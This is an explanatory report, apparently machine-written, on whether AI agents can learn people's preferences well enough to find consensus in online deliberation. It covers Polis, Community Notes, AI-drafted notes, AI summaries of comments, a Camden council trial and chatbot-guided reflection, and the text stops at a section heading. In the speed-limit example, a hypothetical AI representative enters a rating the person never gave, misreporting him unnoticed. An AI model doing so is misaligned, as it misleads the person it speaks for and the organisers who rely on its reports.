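# Can AI agents learn human preferences well enough to find consensus in open online deliberation?

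## What does it mean for an AI agent to find consensus among people?

Open online deliberation is the discussion of a public question on a platform that anyone, or any member of a large population, may join. A city might use it to ask residents about traffic, or a ministry to ask citizens about a draft law. Researchers have built AI systems that read what people write there, predict which proposals each person would accept, and draft statements meant to win wide agreement. Some of these systems only mediate between participants, while others represent people who are absent. Their aims come from political theory, where "deliberation", "preference" and "consensus" each have a long history and more than one meaning.

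### Deliberation, and why it stays small

Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation as "mutual communication that involves weighing and reflecting on preferences, values and interests" in matters of common concern. They keep the definition minimal so that bad deliberation still counts as deliberation. According to Tufts University's *Deliberative democracy*, many practitioners reserve the word for discussion that ends in a group decision, as a jury's does, and call other discussion dialogue. The broader definition suits online platforms better, since a discussion there may run for months without a decision.

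An opinion poll records people's views at one moment, but those views may change when people deliberate and hear each other's reasons. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the Deliberative Poll, which measures this change. Organisers survey a representative sample, let its members study and discuss the issues, and survey them again. In September 2019 he brought 523 Americans to Dallas for a Deliberative Poll called "America in One Room". According to Bzdek's newspaper column *Can deliberation save democracy?*, support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%, support among Democrats for a government bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%, and the two parties ended up closer together on 22 of 26 sharply partisan proposals.

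The participants read vetted briefing papers and questioned competing experts as well as talking to one another, so the discussion may account for only part of the shift. The size of the shift still matters for any attempt to predict preferences. A system that had learned perfectly what the Republicans thought about deportation at the start would have been wrong about at least 39% of them by the end.

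This kind of discussion demands a lot of time from participants. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, which covers close to 300 citizens' assemblies, juries and panels, recommends at least four full days of meeting in person. It also recommends selecting participants at random, using skilled facilitators, and paying participants or covering their expenses, including childcare. The groups are small. Bächtiger and colleagues put citizens' juries at 15 to 20 people, and citizens' assemblies and Deliberative Polls at 150 or more.

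The time it takes to listen limits how many people can deliberate together. If each of 150 members addresses the room for five minutes, the speeches take twelve and a half hours. For 10,000 residents, they would take 833 hours, or about 35 days without a break. Organisers get round this by splitting people into small moderated groups, but then nobody hears most of the other participants, and someone has to relay arguments between groups. Writing is of limited help, because 10,000 comments of a hundred words each add up to a million words, which hardly any resident will read.

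Research on juries, summarised by Bächtiger and colleagues, finds that class, race and (less than it once did) gender affect how much people take part. Forums open to anyone tend to attract people of higher social and economic standing. An open online platform has the same weakness, so its users could agree completely and still not represent their town.

Theorists also disagree about what an equal voice means. Early theorists wanted every participant to have equal influence on the outcome. Knight and Johnson, two political theorists, objected that this gives bad arguments as much weight as good ones, and argued that participants should instead have an equal opportunity to influence it. An AI system that weights every contribution alike comes closer to the earlier ideal of equal influence, whether or not its designers intended this.

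### What there is to learn: preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", which is different from liking X. For example, a resident may find speed limits of 30 and 50 km/h both tolerable and still prefer one of them.

Turning a person's comparisons into a ranking requires two further assumptions, completeness and transitivity. If X ≽ Y means "X is at least as good as Y", completeness means that for any two options the person holds X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both, if indifferent). Transitivity means that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. People violate both assumptions, and incompleteness matters especially here because most residents have never thought about most local proposals.

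The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts gaps in a person's preferences by whether and how they can be filled. Some have one definite answer that the person would reach with a little reflection, and a good interviewer could find it. Others could be filled in several ways, so the answer depends on how the conversation goes. Others cannot be filled at all, as when someone is asked to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda and has no common scale for comparing them.

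Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person wants, such as votes, ratings, written opinions, critiques or interviews. A preference model uses the results to predict how much a given person would agree with a given statement. The model will usually return a number in all three of the cases above, even those where the person has no preference yet. A person's endorsement is their own rating of how much they agree with a statement, and it is the obvious thing to check the model's prediction against.

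*Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) treats a policy preference as the result of values (what matters) and beliefs (what the policy would do). Its example is the Bloomfield Track, a contested road through rainforest in the far north of Australia. One group, called the Pragmatists, cares most about access for an isolated local community, believes the road provides it, and so wants the road kept open. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that tourists use the road more than locals do. A Pragmatist who learned this might change sides without giving up any values. A model that had recorded only "wants the road open" would have no basis for predicting that change.

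### Four things "consensus" can mean

In the strictest sense, consensus is unanimity, which means that everybody agrees, ideally for the same reasons. Dryzek and Niemeyer trace its appeal to Rousseau's idea that people can be bound by a decision and remain free if they all want it. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made unanimity the goal of public debate in his early work, though he later allowed for fair bargains where interests conflict. Joshua Cohen, another early theorist, held that deliberation should aim at reasons that persuade everyone, but conceded that it might have to end in a vote.

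Critics think seeking consensus is itself harmful. Iris Marion Young argued that appeals to unity tend to equate the common good with the interests of the more powerful. The worry has a precedent in the radical groups of the 1970s that made decisions by consensus, where the rule against dissent could hide who was dominating whom.

Broad endorsement is a weaker standard, which requires that most participants, preferably from every camp, rate the statement highly. It can be measured from ratings alone, which probably explains its appeal to people who build AI systems. But someone has to decide what counts as "most" and "highly", and an average rating can hide a minority who detest the statement.

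People can also accept a statement as a fair compromise even if they wish it said something else. Bächtiger and colleagues describe how later theorists came to see fair compromise as a proper goal of deliberation wherever values or interests conflict. Measuring acceptance requires a different survey question from measuring agreement, because a resident who rates their agreement with a speed-limit plan at 3 out of 7 may still be quite ready to live with it.

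Finally, a group may reach an accurate account of how its members disagree. Polis, a platform on which people vote on one another's short comments, aims at something like this. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a related but more demanding outcome, which they call meta-consensus. People who differ over values recognise the other side's values as legitimate, people who differ over facts accept the other side's beliefs as credible, or everyone agrees on what the options are. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) argue in *The Ends of Deliberation* that authentic deliberation ought to produce meta-consensus. An accurate account of a disagreement doesn't guarantee it, since an analyst can describe a quarrel between parents and couriers correctly while each group still thinks the other selfish.

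A claim to have found consensus therefore means little unless we know which of these it refers to. A system could do well on broad endorsement but badly on the map by obscuring a dispute that the council needed to hear about.

### Mediators and representatives

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. With more training, it can follow instructions, such as to summarise two hundred comments or estimate how their writers would react to a proposal. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

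Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training on examples of a particular task. Developers might collect thousands of cases in which a person wrote an opinion and then rated a statement, and adjust the model until its predicted ratings come close to the real ones.

A text embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A program can then measure how close two comments are, commonly by the cosine of the angle between their lists, and sort thousands of comments into clusters. However, two comments can easily be close even when they disagree, as with "lower the limit" and "do not lower the limit".

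An AI mediator reads participants' contributions and drafts statements for them to judge. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which its developers tested on groups in the United Kingdom. A mediator can read a million words of contributions, which no resident will do. However, *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention still limits how many can join in.

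An AI representative contributes, ranks or argues on behalf of one person who is absent. Low and colleagues built a public platform, Habermolt, around such agents. They distinguish representation from simulation, in which researchers have a model imitate people who never see the result. A represented person supplies the views and can inspect and correct what the agent did in their name. A representative's fidelity is how closely its contributions, or their effect on the outcome, match the person's own.

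When a mediator misreads someone, that person can see the draft and object, but a representative's error stands until its user happens to check. Low and colleagues also raise a deeper problem with their own platform, Habermolt. A central justification for deliberation is that it changes people's preferences through reasoned exchange, and on Habermolt most of the exchange takes place between agents. The Republicans in Dallas changed their minds because they were in the room. If their agents had gone instead, it is unclear whose views would have changed, or whether the change would have mattered.

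### One speed limit, three stages

Low and colleagues describe any deliberative system by three questions, which can serve as stages. Representation is how a person's view enters the system, aggregation is how the system combines views into a collective result, and revision is how the result changes when the views do. The scheme also applies without AI. In a citizens' assembly, members speak (representation), facilitators and a rapporteur turn the discussion into a report (aggregation), and members persuade one another along the way (revision).

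Suppose a town asks whether to lower the speed limit on its residential streets from 50 to 30 km/h. Amina, whose daughter walks to school, wants 30 everywhere. Bram, a courier, wants no change because he thinks the lower limit would slow him down by half an hour a day. Chiara, who cycles, favours 30 but worries that nobody will enforce it.

Representing people is fairly simple with a mediator, because each person types a paragraph. If agents represent them instead, Bram's agent may have to write his paragraph from an interview he gave last month about parking. The agent can get from the interview that he drives for a living, but it has to guess the rest, and the guess may be right or wrong.

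To aggregate preferences, the system needs candidate statements, which are texts proposed as the group's shared position, and an aggregation rule, which turns many people's ratings or rankings into one collective result. The candidate that the rule selects is called the consensus statement, however many people agree with it. Here are three candidates, with ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings might come from the participants or from a preference model.

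| Candidate statement | Amina | Bram | Chiara | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h on every residential street | 7 | 1 | 6 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 30 km/h near schools in school hours, 50 elsewhere | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Our streets should be safe for everyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

The third statement would win under any sensible rule but is useless to the council, so the organisers remove it. Either of the other two can win on the same ratings, depending on the rule, so choosing the rule is a political choice. If the highest average wins, the town gets 30 everywhere, over Bram's strong objection. If the system picks the statement that leaves its least satisfied participant least unhappy, the school-hours plan wins, though nobody is very keen on it.

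Bram then calculates how much time he would lose and revises his view. A kilometre takes 72 seconds at 50 km/h and 120 seconds at 30 km/h, and he drives about five kilometres a day on residential streets, so he would lose four minutes a day, not thirty. He cares about his income as much as before, but his belief about the policy has changed, so he raises his rating of the first statement from 1 to 5. That statement's lowest rating is now 5, so it also wins under the second rule.

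Bram could have made the same correction even if deliberation had not changed his mind. Perhaps he never objected much, and his agent entered the 1 because it inferred that a courier would oppose speed limits. The table would change in the same way, but the system would have been misreporting him all along, and may have done so in other discussions that he has not checked.

Whether AI agents can learn human preferences well enough to find consensus therefore depends on three questions. Can a system learn what Bram wants from the little he has told it, on subjects he may not have thought about? Can it combine his view with Amina's and Chiara's by a rule that all three would consider fair? And can anyone measure whether it succeeded, when people might rate a statement highly because they agree with it, because they grudgingly accept it, or because it is too vague to oppose?

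## What can be learned from votes and comments in an open discussion?

Amina, Bram and Chiara each wrote a paragraph about the speed limit. Most visitors to a public platform write less, or nothing, but many will press a button to agree or disagree with someone else's comment. Polis and Community Notes, two widely used systems, infer people's views from these votes. Language models have started to process the written comments, which staff otherwise have to read one by one.

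### How Polis turns votes into a map

A Polis conversation starts with a question and short statements from the organisers. Participants see one statement at a time and press agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to each other. New statements go to the other participants, though in some conversations a moderator must approve them first.

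Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the software stores votes in a matrix with one row per participant and one column per statement. An agree is +1, a disagree is −1 and a pass is 0. Most cells are empty, because people leave after a few minutes while new statements keep arriving. The next step needs a full matrix, so Polis fills each gap with the statement's average vote. If 100 people have voted on "Children should be able to cycle to school", with 60 agreeing, 20 disagreeing and 20 passing, Polis enters 0.4 for everyone who has not seen the statement. It drops people who voted on fewer than seven statements, a cut-off that Small and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary".

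Polis then reduces the matrix to two dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which voters differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. Each direction is a weighted mix of statements. If people who want 30 km/h everywhere also tend to want cycle lanes, agreeing with either statement moves a voter the same way on the map, and Amina and Chiara land close together, with Bram farther away.

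The averages that fill in for missing votes carry no information about the individual, so a person with few votes would always land near the centre. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. A resident who voted on 25 of 100 statements is placed twice as far from the centre as they would be without the correction.

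Finally, the software divides the map into opinion groups by K-means clustering. The procedure places K centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its people, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Polis tries every K from 2 to 5 and keeps the one that gives the tightest and best separated groups. The software doesn't use the wording of the statements to draw the map or form the groups.

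### Scoring agreement across groups

With the groups in place, Polis can look for statements that all of them support. Small and colleagues define the score of a statement as a product over the groups:

score = product over all groups of (1 + agrees in the group) / (2 + votes in the group)

Each factor estimates how likely a member of that group is to agree. Adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes keeps the estimate closer to ½ when votes are few. A group where two out of two people agree gets ¾, and a group that has not voted gets ½. Here are two statements from a conversation with one large group and one small one.

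| Statement | Large group agreeing | Small group agreeing | All voters agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 10 of 20 | 75% | 81/102 × 11/22 = 0.397 |
| B | 60 of 100 | 14 of 20 | 62% | 61/102 × 15/22 = 0.408 |

Statement A has more support overall, but B scores higher because the smaller group likes it better, and the formula gives that group of 20 the same weight as the group of 100. Small and colleagues intend this to protect against a tyranny of the majority.

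One way to score a statement across groups is to multiply the shares of each group that agree with it. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) instead uses the lowest agreement in any group. The two rules can rank statements differently. Suppose one statement has 90% and 50% support in two groups, and another has 65% in both. The first ranks higher if the shares are multiplied (0.45 against 0.42), but the second ranks higher if only the lowest share counts.

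The Polis formula counts passes as votes, so a group that passes on a statement lowers its score as much as a group that opposes it. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, which makes scores from different conversations hard to compare.

Anyone who relies on the score has to trust the groups, because the grouping itself can decide the winner. If the software had split the same 120 people into two mixed groups of 60, each with 45 people agreeing with A and 37 agreeing with B, A would have won by 0.55 to 0.38 without anyone changing their vote.

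### How much of the map comes from the voters?

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, gives some reason to doubt the groups Polis finds. He collected public data from 271 Polis conversations and analysed 119 of them in detail. The median one had 332 participants and 128 statements. Of the 114 conversations for which he lists a number of groups, 85 had exactly two. The software never considers a single group, so it would split even a town that agreed about nearly everything into at least two.

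Polis also starts each round of calculation from the result of the previous one. This keeps the display from jumping as votes come in, but the final groups then depend on those earlier results as well as on the votes. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone, and it changed in 42 of 112 conversations, mostly upwards. He doesn't claim that his numbers are the right ones. Press coverage and official reports often lead with the number of groups as a finding about the public, but it seems too unstable for that. He also found it impossible to reconstruct the published groups from the data that organisers can download.

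The software also determines which statements people see. Its formula favours statements that are new, that separate the groups, or that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposed, other things being equal. After thirty votes, the ratio is 961. This makes sense for a tool meant to find common ground without taking much of anyone's time, but it is a poor way to measure how widely people reject an idea. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement the same chance of being shown, so a council that ran one consultation in 2024 and another in early 2026 used two different procedures, probably without knowing it.

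Gelauff's participation figures show how empty the vote matrix can be. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in conversations with a short list, but only 15% in those where the list kept growing. People cast similar numbers of votes in both, 33 and 27 respectively, during a first visit that lasted just under four minutes. Only 8.5% came back for a second visit.

A smaller oddity is that Polis records authors as agreeing with their own statements, without asking them. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict how they would have voted on their own statements, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the statements he could score. Some of those predictions will be wrong. A single vote also rarely matters once a statement has a hundred, but in the first minutes of a conversation the author's vote may be the only one.

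Agreement is also common. Of the statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. The organisers in the speed-limit example had to throw out the sentence "Our streets should be safe for everyone", but it would do very well on Polis. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method (one based on the theory of voting rules) than by Polis's summary.

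### Community Notes: separating helpfulness from viewpoint

Community Notes applies a similar idea to fact-checking on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

Polis sorts people into groups first and scores statements afterwards. Community Notes does both at once through matrix factorisation, which explains a large and mostly empty table of ratings with a few numbers for each row and each column. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out the equation:

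predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(rater) is how generous the rater is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoint, which the model estimates from the ratings alone. The product of these terms raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i(note), measures how helpful people find the note after the model adjusts for generosity and shared viewpoint. A note goes public if its intercept reaches 0.40 and is labeled "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. In between, it needs more ratings.

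An example shows what the intercept does. Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, 80 raters are on the left (f = −1) and 20 on the right (f = +1), and μ + i(rater) is 0.2 for all of them. One note gets "helpful" ratings from 90% of the left and 10% of the right. Another gets them from 70% of each side. The first gets more in total, 74 against 70. The model fits the first note's ratings with i(note) = 0.3 and f(note) = −0.4, which gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 on the right. It fits the second note's ratings with i(note) = 0.5 and f(note) = 0. Only the second note's intercept, i(note), is above the threshold of 0.40.

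The real fitting procedure also penalises large values, and penalises the intercepts five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms. When viewpoint can explain a pattern of ratings, the fit therefore tends to explain it through the viewpoint terms. A note with only a few ratings usually stays below the threshold, however much those raters liked it.

The viewpoint scale has a single dimension. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more as its data grow. Until then, the model can miss a second line of conflict. If raters split by party on most posts but by country on a few, a note might please raters in both parties but anger those in one country, and a single dimension can capture little of that disagreement.

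Raters also judge helpfulness, and people can find a note accurate and useful while disliking what follows from it. A town could use the same mathematics for its speed-limit debate, but it would have to ask residents whether they support a proposal, and 0.40 might not be a sensible threshold for that question.

### What AI-written notes have changed

In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed letting language models write notes alongside people, with only people rating them. The ratings would also train the models to write notes that both sides accept. A consensus-seeking system needs much the same parts: a model that writes drafts, a public that judges them, and a record of which drafts won people over.

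AI writers have since joined the programme. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested one on X and compared its notes with human ones. The AI's notes ended up as "helpful" 13.07% of the time and "not helpful" 1.12% of the time, compared with 18.02% and 4.13% for human notes. The average scores were nearly the same. One possible explanation is that the model wrote inoffensive notes, which were less likely to end up as either. But its notes also collected fewer ratings because of a disadvantage in timing, and the algorithm holds back notes with few ratings. Even so, the AI had a higher success rate than 84.7% of the individual human writers.

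The larger effect has been on the number of notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with an 86.0% increase in the helpful notes that X shows broadly. Most of the successful AI notes appeared on posts for which no person had proposed a note. Human writers still did better on fast-moving topics and on those that call for nuance. The paper presents one AI writer and compares it only with all the others combined, so it can't show which way of writing notes works best.

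Volunteers still have to rate every one of these notes. Raters, rather than writers, are increasingly in short supply, which is why the same paper describes models that predict which notes deserve raters' attention. An AI mediator that drafts statements for a town would soon face the same shortage, because it could produce a thousand versions of the speed-limit compromise in an afternoon and Bram would look at perhaps thirty.

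### Do AI summaries keep the minority's view?

Votes represent each person as a row of numbers, without the reasons and conditions that people give in comments. But there can be too many comments for one person to read. France's Grand Débat, a national consultation in 2019, drew 1.9 million submissions online. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, which covers 50 cases in 22 countries, lists it among the consultations in which AI tools grouped and analysed the responses. A language model can also write a report on the responses.

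A summary can keep what most people said and lose the rest. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested for this. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, then wrote 750 summaries from samples of different sizes. Six people from a separate group of 4,500 judged each summary. Each judge first wrote down their own opinion, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary represented that opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and how fit it was for policymakers to use.

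The researchers used these human ratings mainly to find a cheaper substitute for human raters. The usual substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that scores texts. General-purpose models did this badly, and their correlation with the human ratings stayed below 0.4 on all four questions. The researchers then trained a small model on the human ratings and got an overall correlation of about 0.48, against about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same comparison. They used this trained judge to score summaries by 18 language models and found that the summaries consistently under-represented minority positions.

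The direction of that finding is plausible and fits earlier work, but a judge model did the scoring, and it agrees with people only moderately. When the researchers ranked the five original summarisers by human ratings and again by the judge model's scores, the two rankings matched perfectly on informativeness (a correlation of 1.00) and least well on representativeness (0.60), the quality that matters most to a minority. With only five summarisers to rank, one swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1.0 to 0.9. The people who rated the summaries had not written any of the comments being summarised, so the test shows whether a summary covers views like an outsider's. A contributor checking for their own argument might be stricter.

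A summary can also misrepresent how many people hold each view, and none of the four ratings measures this directly. Suppose 270 of 300 residents want the lower speed limit. A summary that reports "strong support, though some residents raised concerns about journey times" mentions the minority, but the same words could describe a split of 170 to 130. A council can guard against this by having each comment labelled for or against, checking a sample of the labels by hand, and printing the counts next to the summary. The counts would describe only the people who wrote in, but anyone could verify them.

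### What happened in Camden

In September 2025 the London borough of Camden began a trial of Waves, a low-cost method for involving many residents in a decision. Demos, a British think tank, led the programme, which had a delivery budget of £31,500, excluding staff time. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of what worked.

The council first asked residents what would matter most to them if they or someone close to them needed care because of old age, illness or disability. Any resident aged 16 or over could answer, and those who did entered a draw for £1,000.

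| Phase | Who took part | What they did | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autumn 2025 | Over 1,200 residents | Submitted 2,235 priorities and voted on one another's | Remesh, a survey platform that predicts unseen votes |
| 2, late 2025 | 41 panel members | Ranked ten themes and proposed actions | Zoom; PSi, for audio discussion and voting; KnowMore, an AI tool for questions about the evidence |
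| 3, early 2026 | 564 residents with complete responses | Commented on a summary of the findings | Remesh |
| 4, spring 2026 | 30 returning panel members | Wrote and voted on final expectations | Zoom |

Remesh showed each resident a random selection of other people's answers to vote on, and predicted how they would have voted on the rest. The council decided not to use the predictions or the areas of consensus that Remesh derived from them, because the company had not resolved the council's technical questions. This shows that an organiser who has to defend a result in public may reject predictions that nobody can explain, but it isn't evidence that the predictions were wrong. PSi's automatic analysis was less mature than the council had expected, and staff had to check it by hand. Hardly anyone used KnowMore.

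Another difficulty with PSi, familiar from Polis, was the number of ideas. The panel had 71 to rank, PSi cut the discussions to ten minutes, and each person saw only some of the ideas before the least popular ones dropped out. The council concluded that the exercise "lacked sufficient rigor". It had more confidence in the panel's ranking of the ten themes, which a larger share of the members had discussed.

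Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, written during the third phase, gives a more positive account of the same sessions. PSi ran its discussions largely without human facilitators and nudged people who had not spoken. Between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their views. But one participant reported that two people in the group "hardly said a word", and attributed this to nerves.

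The clearest consensus came in the final vote, after 12 hours of sessions on Zoom. The 30 remaining members voted on what they expected of the council, the government, care workers, the community and individuals. They had agreed beforehand that 73% would count as consensus, and support in the five areas ranged from 83% to 97%. If all 30 voted, between one and five people were against in each area. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) presents the result as a clear mandate. Members reached it through human facilitation, expert briefings and repeated redrafting, without any AI predictions of their preferences.

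### Other consultations

Camden reported its process in more detail than most organisers. The OECD study, a joint project with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, relies on desk research, and the OECD warns that its findings don't generalise to other uses of AI in participation. The study's cases do show what officials ask the technology to do.

In 2024 the city of Cambridge asked residents how the northern part of the city should look as it developed. They answered a survey and pinned comments to a map. The city then drafted five design principles and asked residents for their views on them. An AI tool called Insights sorted the responses and generated a report. The consultation team estimated that this cut the analysis time by about half, but that estimate doesn't show how well the report matched the comments.

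In April 2025, people in Derry/Londonderry, Northern Ireland, held a three-day community dialogue on how to make the city safer and fairer. An AI tool called Echo transcribed the conversations, picked out topics and drafted reports for the facilitators. In 2021, Madrid tried language processing on its participation platform to suggest proposals, group people by interest and summarise comments. Participants felt less overloaded, but the comment summaries needed more work.

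In the largest recent case, over 18,000 people used Polis to take part in "What do you think, Finland?", which the innovation agency Sitra ran in 2024 (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2026). *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a much smaller consultation on AI regulation, run by the Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan in December 2024. In that consultation, 104 people voted on Polis, and 44 self-selected participants attended a workshop in Taipei.

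### What votes and comments leave out

The largest gap in all these cases is the views of people who never took part. Camden made a particular effort to reach men, who had been less likely to respond to open invitations, but they still made up only 29% of participants in the first phase and 31% in the third. The panel was a better cross-section of the borough, but the organisers drew it by lottery from nearly 800 people who had already answered once and wanted to do more. A lottery among volunteers can match a town's mix of ages and ethnicities, but it can't include people who dislike consultations.

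The error can be large. Suppose 1,000 of a town's 10,000 residents vote on a platform and 70% of them favour a lower speed limit. If only 40% of the other 9,000 favour it, support across the town is 43%, so the consensus on the platform is a minority view in the town. Giving extra weight to the votes of under-represented groups helps only if the members who took part think like those who didn't, and they may not. In an international OECD survey in 2023, fewer than one in three people expected their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. People who expect the council to ignore their opinions have little reason to take part, and they could well have different views about what it should do.

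*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that online deliberation tools commonly infer the votes people did not cast from those they did. This works if people see statements at random, but it is less reliable when the software chooses the statements and people leave because they are bored or annoyed. The records also don't always show who is voting. Polis recognises a participant by a browser cookie, so one person with a phone and a laptop can count as two, and people can also set up fake accounts.

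Votes also don't show how strongly people feel. Bram's livelihood may depend on the speed limit, while someone who lives on a quiet cul-de-sac and never drives has only a mild opinion, but each gets one vote of +1 or −1. A pass could mean that the voter is undecided, doesn't care, or found the statement confusing. Gelauff found that people take about 10% longer to vote on a statement when they are on the minority side. The delay may be a weak sign of strong feeling, but it is as likely to come from doubt as from conviction.

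Reasons are the hardest thing to recover. A vote would have shown that Dryzek and Niemeyer's Pragmatists wanted the rainforest road open, but not why. Without the reasons, people can also seem to have reached a consensus when they want different things. Suppose Amina and Bram both agree that "the council should sort out Mill Road first", but she wants a pedestrian crossing and he wants the potholes fixed. Polis would record support from both sides and give the statement a high score, and it can't ask either of them a follow-up question.

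## How well can a model predict what one person will endorse?

Amina and Bram both wanted the council to sort out Mill Road but meant different things by it, and their votes could not show the difference. Some systems also ask people to write or talk, then use their words to predict how each person would rate a draft they haven't seen. Without predictions, a mediator that wrote 16 versions of a speed-limit compromise for five people would have to collect 80 ratings to choose one.

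### What systems ask people for

Systems differ a good deal in what they ask for. Here is what each kind of input might tell a model about Bram.

| What Bram gives | His effort | What a model could learn | What it would still have to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, job, postcode | Seconds | He drives for a living | Nearly everything else |
| Votes or ratings | Seconds each | He opposes 30 km/h everywhere | Why |
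| Choices between two proposals | Seconds each | He prefers a school zone to speed bumps | Whether he likes either |
| A written opinion | About five minutes | He expects to lose half an hour a day | His view of exceptions he did not mention |
| A critique of a draft | A few minutes more | He would accept the school zone if it ended at nine | His view of a very different draft |
| An interview | Much longer | How he works and what worries him | His view of topics that never came up |
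| Answers to past surveys | None | His general outlook | His view of this street |

Even a short paragraph reveals a lot about how its writer will rate a proposal. In the Habermas Machine study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), participants wrote opinions averaging 65 words. The researchers turned each opinion into an embedding and measured where it fell on a line between "agree" and "disagree". This position had a correlation of 0.64 with the writer's own rating, so it accounts for about 41% of the variation in ratings (0.64 squared). A good reader would predict ratings better than this crude measure, but two people who write the same paragraph may still rate a proposal 5 and 7.

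Critiques add information that a participant's first paragraph lacks. In another experiment by Tessler and colleagues, 245 people critiqued a draft and then ranked revised statements, some from a version of the system that was given the critiques and others from a version that was not. Participants preferred the statements informed by the critiques.

A reflective conversation can improve predictions further. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model led people through a dialogue in which they criticised the behaviour of software agents. A second model then used the transcript to judge new examples as that person would. It was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the reflection. Only 30 people took part, and they were not judging public policies. The paper describes users as constructing their preferences during the dialogue, so the questions may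 have helped create the views that the model later predicted.

### Asking can change the answer

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such questions in a randomised trial of 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each participant read a neutral primer on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition. They rated the policy from 1 to 7, then spent seven minutes on one of three activities.

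About a third of the participants talked to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. It asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Another third answered much the same questions alone in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again and discussed it with their group in a text chat.

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
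|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change by the end, in scale points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The chatbot made people reconsider sooner, but the other groups had caught up by the end of the discussion. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not steer anyone, and they also found no difference in the direction of the changes. That is reassuring where a discussion follows. But an agent that interviews Bram and then represents him in his absence acts on the view he held just after the interview, and he never gets the discussion that evened out the differences between groups in the trial.

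The reflection also changed what people said to each other. A language model scored the messages on, among other things, how well they justified a position, how respectful they were and how hard their writers tried to find agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, which put 61.8% of them above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had written alone. Only groups whose members disagreed at the start showed a detectable benefit.

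The same model, Google's gemma-4-31b-it, both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to a style of argument that its own questions encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with a second model's and with human judgements of 108 messages, and report that its scores were reliable, which makes such bias less of a worry.

The result for solitary writing matters more for existing mediators, since most of them begin by asking people to write an opinion alone. In the trial, this did not detectably improve the discussion. People who wrote alone also took slightly more extreme positions afterwards than people who had watched the video (by 0.14 standard deviations, in an exploratory analysis), although they rated their own understanding of the policy lower. Asking people to write alone first may therefore push their views a little further apart before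 mediation begins.

### What a prediction has to beat

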